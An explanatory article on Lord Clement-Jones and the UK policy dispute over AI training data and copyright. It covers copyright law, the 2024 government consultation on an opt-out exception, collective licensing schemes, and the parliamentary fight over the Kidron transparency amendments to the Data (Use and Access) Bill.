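# Lord Clement-Jones on AI, copyright and training data

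## Clement-Jones, UK copyright law and the 2024 consultation

Tim Clement-Jones, Lord Clement-Jones, is a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, and has worked on artificial intelligence policy since 2017. In 2024 and 2025 he was prominent in a dispute over generative AI, which produces text, images or music. Developers train these systems on enormous numbers of existing works, many of them in copyright. Clement-Jones argued that developers must license those works, which means getting permission on agreed terms and usually paying, and must disclose what they use. The Labour government preferred an opt-out, under which developers could train on a work unless its owner had expressly refused. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government gave up that preference without choosing another rule.

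### His work on AI before the dispute

Clement-Jones is a solicitor who became a life peer in 1998. He co-founded the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal forum for MPs and peers, and has long belonged to the one on intellectual property. He has spoken for his party in the Lords on science, innovation and technology. He wrote a book on AI regulation, *Living with the Algorithm* (2024), and chairs the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects licence fees and pays them to writers.

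His best-known role in the field was chairing the thirteen-member Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the Lords appointed in June 2017. He later told the House in a debate that the committee had considered about 225 written submissions and 22 sessions of oral evidence in nine months, and had made 74 recommendations (Parallel Parliament, 2018).

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* in April 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out. Its chapter on data is mainly about access. Universities, charities and small firms complained to the committee that they could not find large, good datasets, while the big and mostly American technology companies generated their own. The committee recommended opening publicly held data to AI developers where appropriate, and asked the government and the competition regulator to review whether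 large companies were monopolising data.

Neither the committee's data chapter nor the recommendations drawn from it mention copyright. This is a little surprising, because a government-commissioned review by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti had already raised the subject in 2017. It recommended that the right to read published research should also be the right to mine it, a point picked up by Communia, an association that campaigns for broader copyright exceptions. The committee did take other ideas from the review, including "data trusts" for sharing datasets between organisations.

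His later position is partly a continuation and partly new. The distrust of large technology companies was already there in 2018, as was the idea that whoever holds valuable data should get a fair price for it. The committee wanted public bodies such as the National Health Service to have help valuing their data before they made deals with private firms, and the same reasoning extends easily from hospital records to novels.

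The diagnosis changed between 2018 and 2025. In 2018 the problem was that too few developers had access to data, and Clement-Jones told the Lords it was vital that small firms should get it. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also observed that people can copy datasets at almost no cost and use them in many ways without reducing their value. But in *Creative Industries*, a Lords debate of 30 January 2025, Clement-Jones argued that once a developer has trained a model on a work taken without permission, the commercial value has already gone. Both claims can be true, because an app built on bus timetables does not compete with the timetables, whereas a system trained on illustrations may well compete with illustrators. The 2018 chapter does not draw that distinction.

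His preferred remedy hardened too. The committee thought AI-specific regulation inappropriate at that stage and proposed a voluntary ethical code. By 2025 he was asking for duties in statute. (Some caution is in order here, as a committee report is a text that thirteen people could agree on, and it may not record everything its chairman thought.)

### Where the copying happens

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but anyone may use the facts and ideas. A person who learns history from a library book therefore owes the author nothing for what they learn. The legal difficulty with AI is that a computer must copy a work to analyse it, and building a generative model involves several rounds of copying.

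Developers first collect the training data. They use crawlers, which are programs that automatically visit web pages and save their text and images, and they also obtain ready-made collections from other organisations. The resulting stored dataset may contain billions of items. This is the plainest copying in the whole process, because the developer keeps entire works or large parts of them.

Next the developer prepares the data. According to the UK government's 2026 report, this may involve removing duplicates, filtering out poor or harmful material, and "tokenising" the text, which means breaking it into words or parts of words and replacing each with a number. Developers of image models often compress pictures into a form that records features such as shapes and textures instead of individual pixels. Each of these steps produces another version of the material, less recognisable to a reader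 or viewer than the last.

The next step is training, in which the software loads portions of the dataset into memory and gives the model, say, the opening words of a sentence. The model predicts the next word. The software compares the prediction with the word the author wrote and adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, so that the right word becomes slightly more probable next time. It repeats this across the dataset. For images, a common method is to add visual noise to a picture in steps and have the model predict the noise, until it can run the process backwards and produce a picture from noise alone.

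Training leaves the developer with a set of parameters, which does not store the books as files. Whether those parameters can themselves be a copy is a separate legal question, but earlier copies existed on disk and in memory either way.

Copying can also happen after the main training run. A company may fine-tune a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as legislation and case law for a legal research tool. An AI search assistant may fetch documents to answer a user's question. The UK government noted that when British developers train models, they are often fine-tuning a base model from another country, which matters because copyright law applies country by country.

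### What the law allowed in 2024

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 governs copyright in the UK. Section 16 gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it and to authorise others to do so. Under section 17, copying includes electronic storage and transient copies. A developer who collects, stores and processes copyright works in the UK therefore needs the owners' permission at each step, unless an exception applies.

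The words "in the UK" matter because copyright is territorial. The law that applies is normally that of the country where the copying takes place. If a company copies a British author's book on servers in the United States, the author has to rely on American law, under which developers plead "fair use", a defence that courts decide case by case.

Two of the British exceptions come close to AI training:

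- **Section 28A** covers temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process and have no independent economic significance. Web browsing depends on copies of this sort. A training dataset that a company keeps for months is hard to describe in those terms.
- **Section 29A** is the UK's exception for text and data mining (TDM), meaning the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or other data. Since 2014 anyone with lawful access to a work has been able to copy it for computational analysis, provided that the sole purpose is non-commercial research.

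Section 29A lets a university team download thousands of journal articles from its library's subscriptions and analyse them by computer, and a publisher cannot use a contract to take that right away. But the team infringes copyright if it passes its copies to somebody else without the owners' permission. The section does not cover a company training a commercial model.

Some AI developers argued that existing copyright exceptions covered their training, but copyright owners rejected this. The government considered the law unclear enough to need changing, while Clement-Jones thought it was perfectly clear.

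### The exception of 2022

According to *Copyright and AI*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, the December 2024 consultation was the third on AI and intellectual property in five years, after a call for views in 2020 and a narrower consultation in 2021. The 2021 consultation led to an earlier attempt to change the law, when the Conservative government announced in June 2022 that it would introduce a new TDM exception. *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the exception would have covered any commercial purpose, including AI training, and that owners could not have opted out.

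That went further than the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which allows commercial mining but lets owners reserve their rights against it. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz pointed out this difference in evidence to a parliamentary committee, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Another witness objected that businesses of any size, anywhere in the world, would be able to mine his members' data for free. The digital minister, Julia Lopez, told the same committee that intellectual property was the "lifeblood" of many creative businesses and signalled a retreat.

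The government officially retreated in February 2023, when the science minister George Freeman told the Commons that it would not proceed with the exception. Officials then brought creative businesses and AI developers together to negotiate a voluntary code of practice, but a year later the government conceded that the two sides could not agree on one. By January 2025 a new government had revived the idea of an exception in a modified form. "We all thought this had been put to bed under the last Government," Clement-Jones told the Lords that month.

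### The four options

That revival came on 17 December 2024, when the UK government published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a consultation open for ten weeks. Ministers wanted to give owners control over their works and the ability to seek payment, give developers easy and lawful access to large volumes of material, and give both sides more transparency. They compared four options.

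| Option | What it would mean | The government's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Do nothing | Copyright law stays as it is | Legal uncertainty continues, with small firms and new entrants especially exposed |
| 1. Strengthen copyright, requiring licensing in all cases | Developers need an express licence to train on copyright works, and firms serving the UK cannot escape this by training abroad | A clear route to payment, but a less competitive UK, and perhaps no access to some of the most capable models |
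| 2. A broad data mining exception | Developers may mine works for any purpose, without permission and with few or no restrictions | Better access for developers, but owners lose control and payment |
| 3. A data mining exception with an opt-out and transparency measures | Developers may mine works to which they have lawful access, unless the owner has reserved the rights | Preferred, as able to meet all three objectives |

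Option 2 is close to the 2022 plan. Ministers thought it would harm creative businesses and might conflict with the UK's treaty obligations. International copyright agreements allow exceptions only in certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. An exception that allows any work to be copied for any purpose may not meet those conditions.

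Option 1 is the closest to what Clement-Jones wanted. The UK government rejected it, arguing that developers would build their models in the EU or the United States, where the laws were less restrictive. Copyright owners might then gain a stronger legal right but sell few extra licences.

The case for option 3 depended on dividing the market. In the government's example, a news publisher would routinely reserve its rights and then negotiate paid licences with AI companies. Developers would be free to use the rest of the web, which ministers took to be mostly of lower value. Many companies also already knew the arrangement from EU law. Option 3 would have reversed the default under the 1988 Act, so that owners who said nothing would lose the right to refuse commercial training instead of keeping it.

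Ministers attached conditions to the exception, which would apply only to works that a developer could lawfully access, whether on the open web or through a subscription. Owners of online works would reserve their rights in a standard machine-readable format, and a developer who ignored a reservation would infringe copyright. Developers would also have to be transparent about the works they trained on. The UK government called these measures fundamental and promised not to introduce an exception without them.

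In the consultation, the government also acknowledged that workable tools for reserving rights were still far off. More than half of news publishers were already blocking the main AI crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers may not visit. But robots.txt works for whole sites and cannot attach a refusal to an individual work, so it is little help to a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's pages. The government wrote that owners also could not use it to allow search indexing while refusing generative AI. A reservation on one copy of a work would not necessarily protect other copies in circulation, and ministers asked respondents what developers ought to do about those. Even in the EU, where the opt-out was already law, ministers found it unclear what counted as a valid reservation and whether the system had produced more licensing. The government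 therefore could not yet bring its preferred option into force under the conditions it had set.

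## His case for licensing and against an opt-out

Clement-Jones made most of his case in a short speech on 30 January 2025, six weeks into the consultation. Peers were debating the opt-out plan in Grand Committee, where any member of the Lords may speak but nobody votes. The House had debated Baroness Kidron's amendments on the same subject two days earlier. Clement-Jones added to his case in the main chamber on 12 May.

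Clement-Jones began by saying that AI clearly has many creative uses, and cited Paul McCartney, who had made the same point the previous Sunday. He objected to artists being "at the mercy of it", but not to developers training on an artist's work once they had asked and agreed terms.

### The argument against the opt-out

The consultation started from the premise that the law was uncertain. Clement-Jones called the premise false, arguing that UK law already obliges commercial developers to license the data they train on. An exception with an opt-out looks like a compromise if the law is unclear, but if the law already requires a licence, the exception takes a right away from authors and gives them in return only a power to refuse that they already had. He therefore complained that the government's "balance" was all take and no give. The 1988 Act supports his position when the copying happens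 in Britain, but much less when a company trains a model in California and sells it in London.

Ministers may also do commercial harm when they call the law uncertain. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) includes testimony from Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive who runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators' rights. He counted at least nine occasions on which ministers had told the Commons that the law was uncertain, and argued that such statements discourage companies from paying. Reema Selhi of DACS, which collects fees for visual artists, said it had approached almost every company with an image generator about a licence, and many replied that they would wait for the outcome of the consultation. Both witnesses speak for rights holders, but one would expect companies to put off buying a licence if they might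 soon be able to use the work for free.

Clement-Jones next argued that a licensing market already exists. He listed OpenAI's agreements with News Corp, Axel Springer, the Atlantic and Reuters, pointed to the collecting societies, and concluded that there could be "no excuse of market failure". The difficulty of tracking down the owners of billions of items is a poor reason for an exception if companies already strike deals and societies already sell permissions in bulk. Newton-Rex told the committee that HarperCollins was licensing books at $5,000 each and that his former employer, Stability AI, had licensed 800,000 songs in return for a share of revenue. Both deals and lawsuits have continued. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, reported in October that Reach and CNN had become Google's AI news partners while USA Today Co was suing OpenAI.

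Selhi is on his side, but a distinction she drew for the Communications and Digital Committee weakens this part of the case. She said that Getty Images' agreement with the AI search company Perplexity gave Perplexity access to high-quality pictures and the data describing them. A company can pay for that and still maintain that it needs no permission to train on pictures it finds on the open web. DACS has its own bank of about 200,000 images, some of them from the Andy Warhol Foundation's archive and available nowhere else, and no AI company has wanted to pay for it. The deals therefore show that developers will pay some large owners for some things, but not that they accept a general duty to license.

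Clement-Jones then attacked the opt-out on practical grounds. He said that no effective system for reserving rights existed anywhere in the world, which made the plan "entirely speculative". The consultation had conceded much of this. ALCS's *UK AI Regulation*, a policy paper from before he became ALCS's chair, adds that a refusal stored in a file's metadata often gets separated from the work.

Newton-Rex's own choral music is harder to protect with an opt-out. A choir buys the sheet music, performs the piece and may broadcast a recording, all without consulting him, so he never has the chance to attach an opt-out to that recording. A better version of robots.txt would not help, because the developer would need a way to recognise the composition itself, wherever it turned up and whoever had posted it.

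"How can rights owners opt out of something they do not know about?" Clement-Jones asked. Developers could scrape a site without saying who they were, or train on pages collected for another purpose. The ALCS paper reports a survey with 13,500 responses from members, in which 77% did not know whether anyone had used their work to train AI. An author can refuse all AI training in advance without knowing of any particular case, but the argument is stronger on enforcement, because an author who cannot see what a developer copied cannot tell whether the developer respected the refusal.

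An author's refusal may also come too late. Clement-Jones said there was no way to delete data from a trained model, so an author who opts out a month late can't withdraw the work from models trained on it in the meantime. The developer can leave the work out of its next model, but the current one stays on sale. Licensing requires permission before copying, so authors don't have to act to protect their work.

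In May he put more emphasis on the burden on creators. According to the parliamentary record on Parallel Parliament, he told the House that an opt-out makes creators police the use of their own work and rewards companies for scraping they had already done without permission. He thought the plan would harm the creative industries for a minimal gain to a few global technology companies, and that it could damage public trust in the AI sector.

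There is some evidence that the default determines the outcome. Newton-Rex told the Communications and Digital Committee that he had once run an opt-out scheme at an AI company, and that fewer than 10% of the people who could opt out did so. He attributed this to missed emails and confusion. This was one scheme at one company, and some of those who didn't opt out may not have minded. But 91% of the writers in the ALCS survey thought developers should ask their permission, which suggests that few were indifferent, though writers with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

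The last argument in Clement-Jones's January speech is aimed at people who care more about AI than about authors. He argued that if publishers and artists lose control of their work, investment in new work will fall, and developers will run short of the high-quality data that is their "essential fuel". He gave no figures for this forecast. (He also noted the irony that OpenAI was by then complaining about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, training on OpenAI's intellectual property.) Even if he is right, self-interest would not necessarily lead a company to pay, because every developer benefits from new writing whether or not it has contributed, and this is a reason to want a legal duty to pay.

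If a reliable register could recognise works wherever they appeared, and Parliament forced developers to disclose their sources, the complaints about missing tools and secret scraping would be much weaker. The claims about existing law and the burden would still apply. Clement-Jones told peers that "we absolutely should not expect artists to have to opt out", so he would presumably object even to an opt-out that worked perfectly.

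### What he asked for

Clement-Jones's demands were mostly about disclosure. He wanted developers to disclose the identity and purpose of their crawlers, and to run separate crawlers for separate purposes, which would let a publisher refuse training and still appear in search results. In May he also supported requiring developers to record where and when they collected copyright material, and he said that voluntary measures would not be enough.

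He also wanted these rules to cover any developer that markets its product in the UK, wherever the scraping takes place. This was his answer to the problem of models trained in California and to the government's objection that compulsory licensing would drive developers abroad.

Lord Clement-Jones reads the 1988 Act as already imposing a duty to license, so his speech does not ask for a new one. Authors lack the information they need to enforce the existing duty. Although he considers the law clear, he asked for "a clear statement about copyright", probably because he wanted ministers to stop saying otherwise. He finished by asking the minister to withdraw the opt-out as the preferred option, and said the creative industries would be "dancing in the streets" if he did.

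### A collective licence for AI training

The collecting societies are preparing a collective licence that would help AI developers get permission for very large numbers of books. ALCS and Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), its counterpart for publishers, announced in April 2025 that they had agreed to the new licence, which covers generative AI. ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025) described it as the first of its kind in the UK, intended for copyright owners who cannot negotiate with AI companies themselves.

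The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), a non-profit body owned by ALCS, PLS and two visual artists' societies, is developing the licence. For some forty years it has sold collective licences, each covering many owners' works, so a company that buys one can copy from a large stock of books and magazines without writing to each author. The CLA passes the money to its four member societies, which pay the people they represent.

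The AI licence follows this pattern, except that the buyer needs the texts as well as the permission. Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*, a law firm's briefing, describes the steps. A publisher opts in and chooses which works to offer and which uses to permit. The permitted uses may be training a model, fine-tuning one, or retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI tool looks up documents to answer a question. The works go into an online repository. An AI company pays a fee for access and follows the usage guidelines, and the revenue goes to the owners. A small gardening publisher, for instance, could let an AI assistant consult its books when answering questions but refuse to let anyone train on them.

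CLA's *Generative AI Solution for Businesses* adds that the agency would indemnify buyers against third-party infringement claims. ALCS is involved because authors may still own the relevant rights. In its policy paper, ALCS warns against assuming that writers signed away AI training rights in contracts that predate the idea.

For now the licence covers only text. Selhi told the Communications and Digital Committee that DACS and the other visual artists' society have stayed out of it because the same picture may appear on a book cover, inside the book and in a visitor's photograph of a gallery wall. The societies cannot work out which licence should cover an image until developers disclose where they found it.

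Writers seem willing to join. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reported that about 81% of ALCS's respondents would welcome a collective arrangement, while 72% wanted to keep the right to opt out of it. (An opt-out of this sort means leaving a scheme that pays, which is a much milder thing than the government's version.)

The CLA first planned to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025, but that December its general counsel, Serena Dederding, told the Lords committee that it would come "in the next year". Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, reported that publishers could start opting in in March 2026 and that the CLA had begun early discussions with AI companies. The CLA's page for businesses had an enquiry form but no price. According to Wiggin, ALCS had said earlier that it was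 too soon to predict how large the fees would be.

PLS's *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* still described collective licensing as "a possible route" and named no customer, yet it also called it "already a workable, scalable model", which seems premature. A different scheme, the Internet Licensing Collective, found a customer sooner. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reported in November that the collective had signed its first buyer, for content used in AI search.

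It is unclear who will buy the British licence. Tom West, who runs PLS, told Tobitt that the big developers would eventually buy it because websites are blocking scrapers, lawsuits are multiplying, and companies need writing by humans. But Dederding had found interest "particularly among enterprise", meaning organisations that want to train small models for their own business. Those are not the companies Clement-Jones was complaining about. The scheme is voluntary for both buyers and sellers, and a developer that believes it can train for free has little reason to pay. So the licence needs the disclosure rules Clement-Jones was asking for, or at least a court ruling that makes unlicensed training expensive.

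### His declared interests

Clement-Jones chairs ALCS, one of the bodies behind this licence. Parallel Parliament records that he declared this "newly appointed" role in the debate of 12 May 2025, along with his work advising DLA Piper, a global law firm, on AI policy and regulation. He called these interests "more than merely formal".

ALCS (2025) announced his appointment as non-executive chair on 18 March 2025, nearly seven weeks after the January speech. By then he had already said in public that the law was clear, that licensing worked, that authors should not have to opt out, and that UK rules should follow the product, so the post does not explain how he came to those views. The timing is not conclusive, though, because his predecessor's term had ended that same January and ALCS described him as a longtime supporter. The society quite possibly chose him because he agreed with it.

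Lord Clement-Jones did not adopt the whole ALCS programme. The ALCS policy paper asks for compensation for past training, which 92% of the members surveyed wanted, but he did not call for this in his January speech.

ALCS still has a real interest in licensing. It has paid writers more than £700 million since 1977 and would handle a new stream of money if developers had to license. It is a member-owned non-profit, so the gain would go mainly to writers. Anyone can check his reading of the 1988 Act against its text, and his list of OpenAI's deals against news reports. The claim that collecting societies can license AI training at scale deserves more suspicion, because ALCS and its partners are trying to sell such licences and the evidence for the claim is still thin.

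The law firm's interest is less clear. DLA Piper (2026) wrote that stakeholders "on all sides" were keen to obtain legal certainty, which fits the government's premise better than Lord Clement-Jones's.

### From training to grounding

His tone sharpened as the dispute went on. On 11 June he told the Lords that they were debating an issue "that should have been settled long ago" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That November, in ALCS's *Review of the Year 2024–2025* (2025), he promised to defend the society's founding principle of "no use without payment" in the age of AI. This principle is narrower than his position in Parliament, where he also wanted authors to have control. A compulsory levy on AI companies, for example, would satisfy the principle without allowing any author to refuse.

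On 2 March 2026 Lord Clement-Jones widened his demand for licensing. Parallel Parliament's *UK Streaming and Cinema Sector* (2026) records that he declared his ALCS interest and questioned the minister, Baroness Twycross, about the government's forthcoming report on copyright and AI. She had said that she could not yet rule certain things out, so he asked whether she could at least "rule in" the importance of making developers license UK content for both training and grounding their models. She answered that only a foolish and brave minister would pre-empt an unpublished report.

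Grounding means giving a model documents to draw on as it answers, usually by retrieval-augmented generation. His January speech was about training. His newer demand about grounding matches what the CLA's licence covers and follows a change in how people use AI. Publishers' trade bodies complain that AI tools now summarise articles for readers who never visit the publishers' sites.

Not all the arguments about training apply to AI search. Developers cannot remove a novel from a model that has trained on it, but an AI search service can immediately stop retrieving a newspaper's articles, so a late refusal is much more effective. On the other hand, the service uses articles each time it answers, so publishers could earn a regular income instead of a single payment.

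The government's report came out later that month and dropped the preference for an opt-out, and ministers confirmed this position in May, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). Clement-Jones had asked for this change at the end of his speech fourteen months earlier. But the chair of the Commons culture committee said in a September interview, ALCS's *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), that "we are no further forward than we were two years ago".

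## The transparency amendments he backed, and why ministers resisted them

Clement-Jones pursued disclosure mainly through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill mostly about other matters, such as digital identity checks and a register of underground pipes and cables. Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner who sits in the Lords without a party, proposed a series of amendments to make AI developers reveal which copyright works they used. Clement-Jones co-signed the early versions and spoke for the Liberal Democrats in favour of the later ones. The Lords passed every version that Kidron put to a vote, but none became law.

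Kidron had tried something similar with a digital markets bill in January 2024. In Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*, part of Parliament's official record, she recalled that Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then in opposition, had hoped the earlier bill would deliver "long-overdue copyright protection". By 2025 Jones was the minister asking peers to reject Kidron's amendments.

### The full regime

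Kidron's Amendments 204, 205 and 206 came up in Committee on 18 December 2024, the day after the government opened its consultation. The amendments, set out in the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, would have required ministers to write regulations for operators of web crawlers and general-purpose AI models who marketed their products in the UK.

Amendment 204 covered compliance with UK copyright law at every stage, from initial training to retrieval-augmented generation. Under Amendment 205, operators would publish each crawler's name, owner and purpose, list the organisations that received its data, and give copyright owners a contact for complaints. They would also have to ensure that blocking an AI crawler did not lower a site's search ranking. Under Amendment 206, operators would disclose the web addresses they had visited, when they had collected the data, what type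 of data it was, and enough detail to identify individual works. They would update this information every month and show it to copyright owners on request.

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for an opening chapter in her style, and the result is so close that she suspects the developer trained it on her book. Kidron suggested the same test in Committee, using Stephen King. A close match is suggestive, but a model could also have picked up King's style from extracts, reviews and imitators. In 2024 the novelist would have had few ways to find out more. Lord Freyberg, another supporter of the amendments, pointed to the American lawsuit against the image generator Midjourney. In Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Earl of Clancarty contributions to the Data (Use and Access)*, he says artists sued only after a leak revealed the names of more than 16,000 people whose work the company had allegedly used.

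Under Amendment 206, a novelist could have asked an AI developer what its crawlers had taken from her, and received a web address and a date. But the amendment covered only works that crawlers had scraped, and most novels are not on ordinary web pages. A developer that had downloaded a ready-made collection of books containing her novel might have truthfully replied that its crawlers had never scraped it. The amendments also specified no regulator and no penalty.

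Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that the consultation already covered these subjects. Hansard records that when Kidron asked whether he accepted that this was theft, he said it was "unclear what the rights are". She withdrew the amendments, so there was no vote.

Kidron returned on 28 January 2025 with a stronger package of amendments, which Clement-Jones again co-signed. As she explained in Hansard's *Report (2nd Day)* (2025), it kept the duties on copyright compliance, crawlers and works, and put the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, in charge of enforcement. She later told MPs, in *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, that the ICO could fine developers and that copyright owners could also sue them for not complying. The novelist could then have sued a developer for refusing to answer her, without first having to prove what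 she was trying to find out.

The ICO was a slightly odd choice, because earlier that same afternoon Clement-Jones had told peers that it had "a poor record on enforcement" and was reluctant to issue fines. The package partly addressed this concern, since the ICO would have to report on its own performance and copyright owners would not have to rely on it. Kidron favoured the ICO, arguing that it had already studied web scraping in 2024 and that one regulator would be more efficient than two.

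Peers passed the package by 145 votes to 126, according to Alliance News' *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI* (2025), with some Labour and Conservative members rebelling against their front benches. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, preferred to let the consultation finish. Vallance said it would be "premature" to legislate without evidence about which technologies and kinds of oversight would work.

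The government then removed the package in the Commons, where Liberal Democrat MPs failed to restore it. The Commons did add a requirement for ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI within twelve months of the Bill becoming law.

### From regulations to a draft bill

The two Houses now had different versions of the Bill and had to send it back and forth until they agreed on one text, a stage known as ping-pong. Kidron's successive proposals were labelled 49B, 49D and 49F, after the Commons amendment she was responding to.

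On 12 May Kidron proposed Amendment 49B, which Clement-Jones described in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. It would have required ministers to make regulations under which developers had to disclose who owned their crawlers and what they used them for, and keep records of where and when they gathered copyright material. How much this helped the novelist would have depended on how well ministers wrote the regulations, but she could reasonably have hoped to learn where and when developers gathered her book. This time the Conservative front bench helped with the wording and voted in favour. Kidron called the result "decisive".

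The Commons rejected amendment 49B, citing financial privilege, as Kidron told peers a week later (Hansard). MPs control public spending, so they can refuse a Lords amendment solely because it would cost public money, without saying whether it is a good idea. Jones later linked the problem to who would enforce the rules.

Kidron's next version, Amendment 49D, required less and dropped the detailed rules on crawlers. Under the text published by the House of Lords, ministers could finish their own report first and would then have six months to bring forward draft regulations. These would apply to any service that made an AI model available and either had many users in the UK or was aimed at them. The service would have to tell copyright owners whether it had used their works and how it had obtained them. Ministers could add enforcement and apply the rules more lightly to small companies.

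In one way 49D would have served the novelist better than the original amendments, because it covered any use of her book, including a copy from a ready-made collection. But she might have waited eighteen months after the Bill became law for draft regulations, and she might have had nobody to complain to if a developer then ignored her.

The Lords passed 49D on 19 May. Clement-Jones kept his speech short so that the House could vote, and said he had not heard "a single dissenting voice". Camrose, however, now said that at some point the government must get its Bill. Three days later MPs rejected 49D as well. Their stated reason, recorded in the House of Lords paper of 22 May, was that it "would involve charges on public funds".

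Under Amendment 49F, which the Lords passed on 2 June, the Secretary of State would have to make a statement to the Commons within three months of the report, covering the scale of copyright infringement in AI and the harm it did. The government would publish a draft bill on transparency the same day, and committees of both Houses would examine it. The amendment did not require the government to make regulations or to introduce the bill in Parliament.

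The House of Lords text required a fairly tough draft bill. The bill had to include enforcement, which 49D had left optional, and make developers name any third parties who had supplied them with data. Kidron could probably ask for this because a draft takes little effort to write. The novelist could have read the draft bill to find out what information she might one day be entitled to.

Clement-Jones gave this version his "unequivocal and steadfast support", according to Parallel Parliament's *46 Lord Clement-Jones debates involving the Department for Business and Trade* (2025). He argued that the law was sound but authors could not enforce it, and repeated Kidron's line that you cannot enforce what you cannot see. He also interrupted Lord Liddle, a Labour peer defending the government, to ask whose agenda Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State, was pursuing. Kyle had recently accepted that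 existing copyright law was "very certain" but had said it was not fit for purpose, which Clement-Jones thought was worse than calling it uncertain.

MPs rejected 49F partly because, according to Hansard, the Bill already required an impact assessment and a report, which made the statement unnecessary. They did not cite cost. On 4 June the government offered its own amendments instead, but peers voted to insist on 49F. In that debate Clement-Jones described a cartoon he has at home, which shows Alan Milburn, the health secretary in 2001, recoiling from ping-pong balls thrown by Clement-Jones and a Conservative peer over a health bill. Milburn had compromised and got his bill through, and Clement-Jones wanted Kyle to do the same.

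Hansard records that Lord Berkeley of Knighton told the House Kidron had made clear this was her last stand. When MPs refused again, Berkeley made the final attempt on 11 June. His Amendment 49U returned to a direct legal duty, and would have changed the 1988 Act so that developers had to identify the copyright works they used and how they had obtained them, unless they had a licence. On paper, this offered the novelist far more than a draft bill did.

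Clement-Jones called 49U "a reasoned compromise" and promised to back Berkeley "to the hilt" if he put it to a vote. He was plainly angry, telling Jones that he did not hold her personally liable but hoped she felt ashamed of her colleagues in the Commons. The Conservative front bench would not prolong the dispute, and the House accepted the government's text.

### The objections and the replies

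The most practical objection was that developers could not do what the amendments required. Lord Tarassenko, a scientist who has worked with AI companies, wrote to other peers before the vote on 12 May. He did not oppose the campaign in general, and had co-signed a different amendment with Kidron and Clement-Jones on licensing access to valuable public datasets. According to Freyberg, who answered him in the debate, Tarassenko warned that the transparency rules would damage British start-ups but not the American giants. Freyberg thought this echoed the technology companies' claim that disclosure was technically unfeasible.

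Freyberg's counterexample was LAION, an open dataset that documents more than five billion images. Companies already run services that search it for particular owners' pictures, so size alone cannot be the obstacle. But LAION is essentially a list of links and captions, which means its makers had the list from the start. A developer that bought text from several suppliers and kept poor records would find it much harder to produce one, since reconstructing old records is harder than keeping good ones from now on. A web address also does not reveal who owns the copyright in what is on the page.

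Creators also need more than a searchable list. Freyberg had complained in December that artists may learn from existing search tools that their work is in a dataset, but not which companies used it or how.

Baroness Harding, a Conservative supporter of the amendments, was encouraged that DeepSeek would not discuss Tiananmen Square. She reasoned that if developers can exclude a subject so precisely, they can build simple tools for copyright owners. This argument is weak because blocking a topic in a model's answers is a different task from tracing what went into its training. Kidron had better evidence from a five-hour meeting she had held with creators, AI companies and technical experts. She reported that they had found many possible solutions and agreed that the urgent need was to change the incentives.

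Freyberg replied that transparency would make competition fairer for start-ups, since large firms could no longer take works secretly. Kidron added that a company with licences would find disclosure easy because it would already have the paperwork. Neither reply fully addresses the case of a British start-up that fine-tunes an American model. Amendment 49D covered the original training as well as the fine-tuning, so the start-up might have had to account for data it had never seen. Ministers could have solved this with lighter rules for small companies, which 49D expressly allowed.

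Developers also worried about trade secrets. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents the largest technology firms, warned that disclosure could reveal sensitive information and make models less secure. Kidron answered that copyright owners would learn only about their own works, out of billions of items, and that the valuable secrets lay in how a developer selects and weights its data. That is persuasive for a single novelist, but a large publisher asking about its whole catalogue could infer more about a developer's selection. Freyberg suggested giving the information in confidence to bodies that represent creators, which seems a sensible solution.

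Ministers mostly argued about procedure, saying repeatedly that this was the wrong bill. Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* records the government telling the Commons that the Bill "was never intended to be about" AI and copyright. The Earl of Clancarty replied that copyright was integral to any law about the use of data and access to it. Kidron pointed out that the parliamentary clerks had accepted her amendments without difficulty. The objection also became much weaker once the Bill contained a duty to report on copyright and AI.

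MPs could validly reject an amendment on grounds of financial privilege, but that did not explain why the government opposed transparency. Kidron conceded that the ICO would need more staff and called this a small price beside creative industries worth £126 billion a year to the economy. Lord Brennan, a Labour peer, accepted that the Commons had the right to invoke privilege but wanted ministers to argue the amendment on its merits. Clement-Jones said ministers could propose their own version, which would have removed the privilege problem. They never did, and they later opposed 49F, which MPs did not reject on grounds of cost.

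Jones's more substantial argument was that the amendments prejudged the consultation. According to Hansard, she asked in the debate of 2 June what peers would say to the 11,500 people who had responded if Parliament had already decided the outcome. Kidron answered that most of them were creative people and companies who would be delighted. That is a weak answer, because a consultation isn't decided by how many respondents favour each side.

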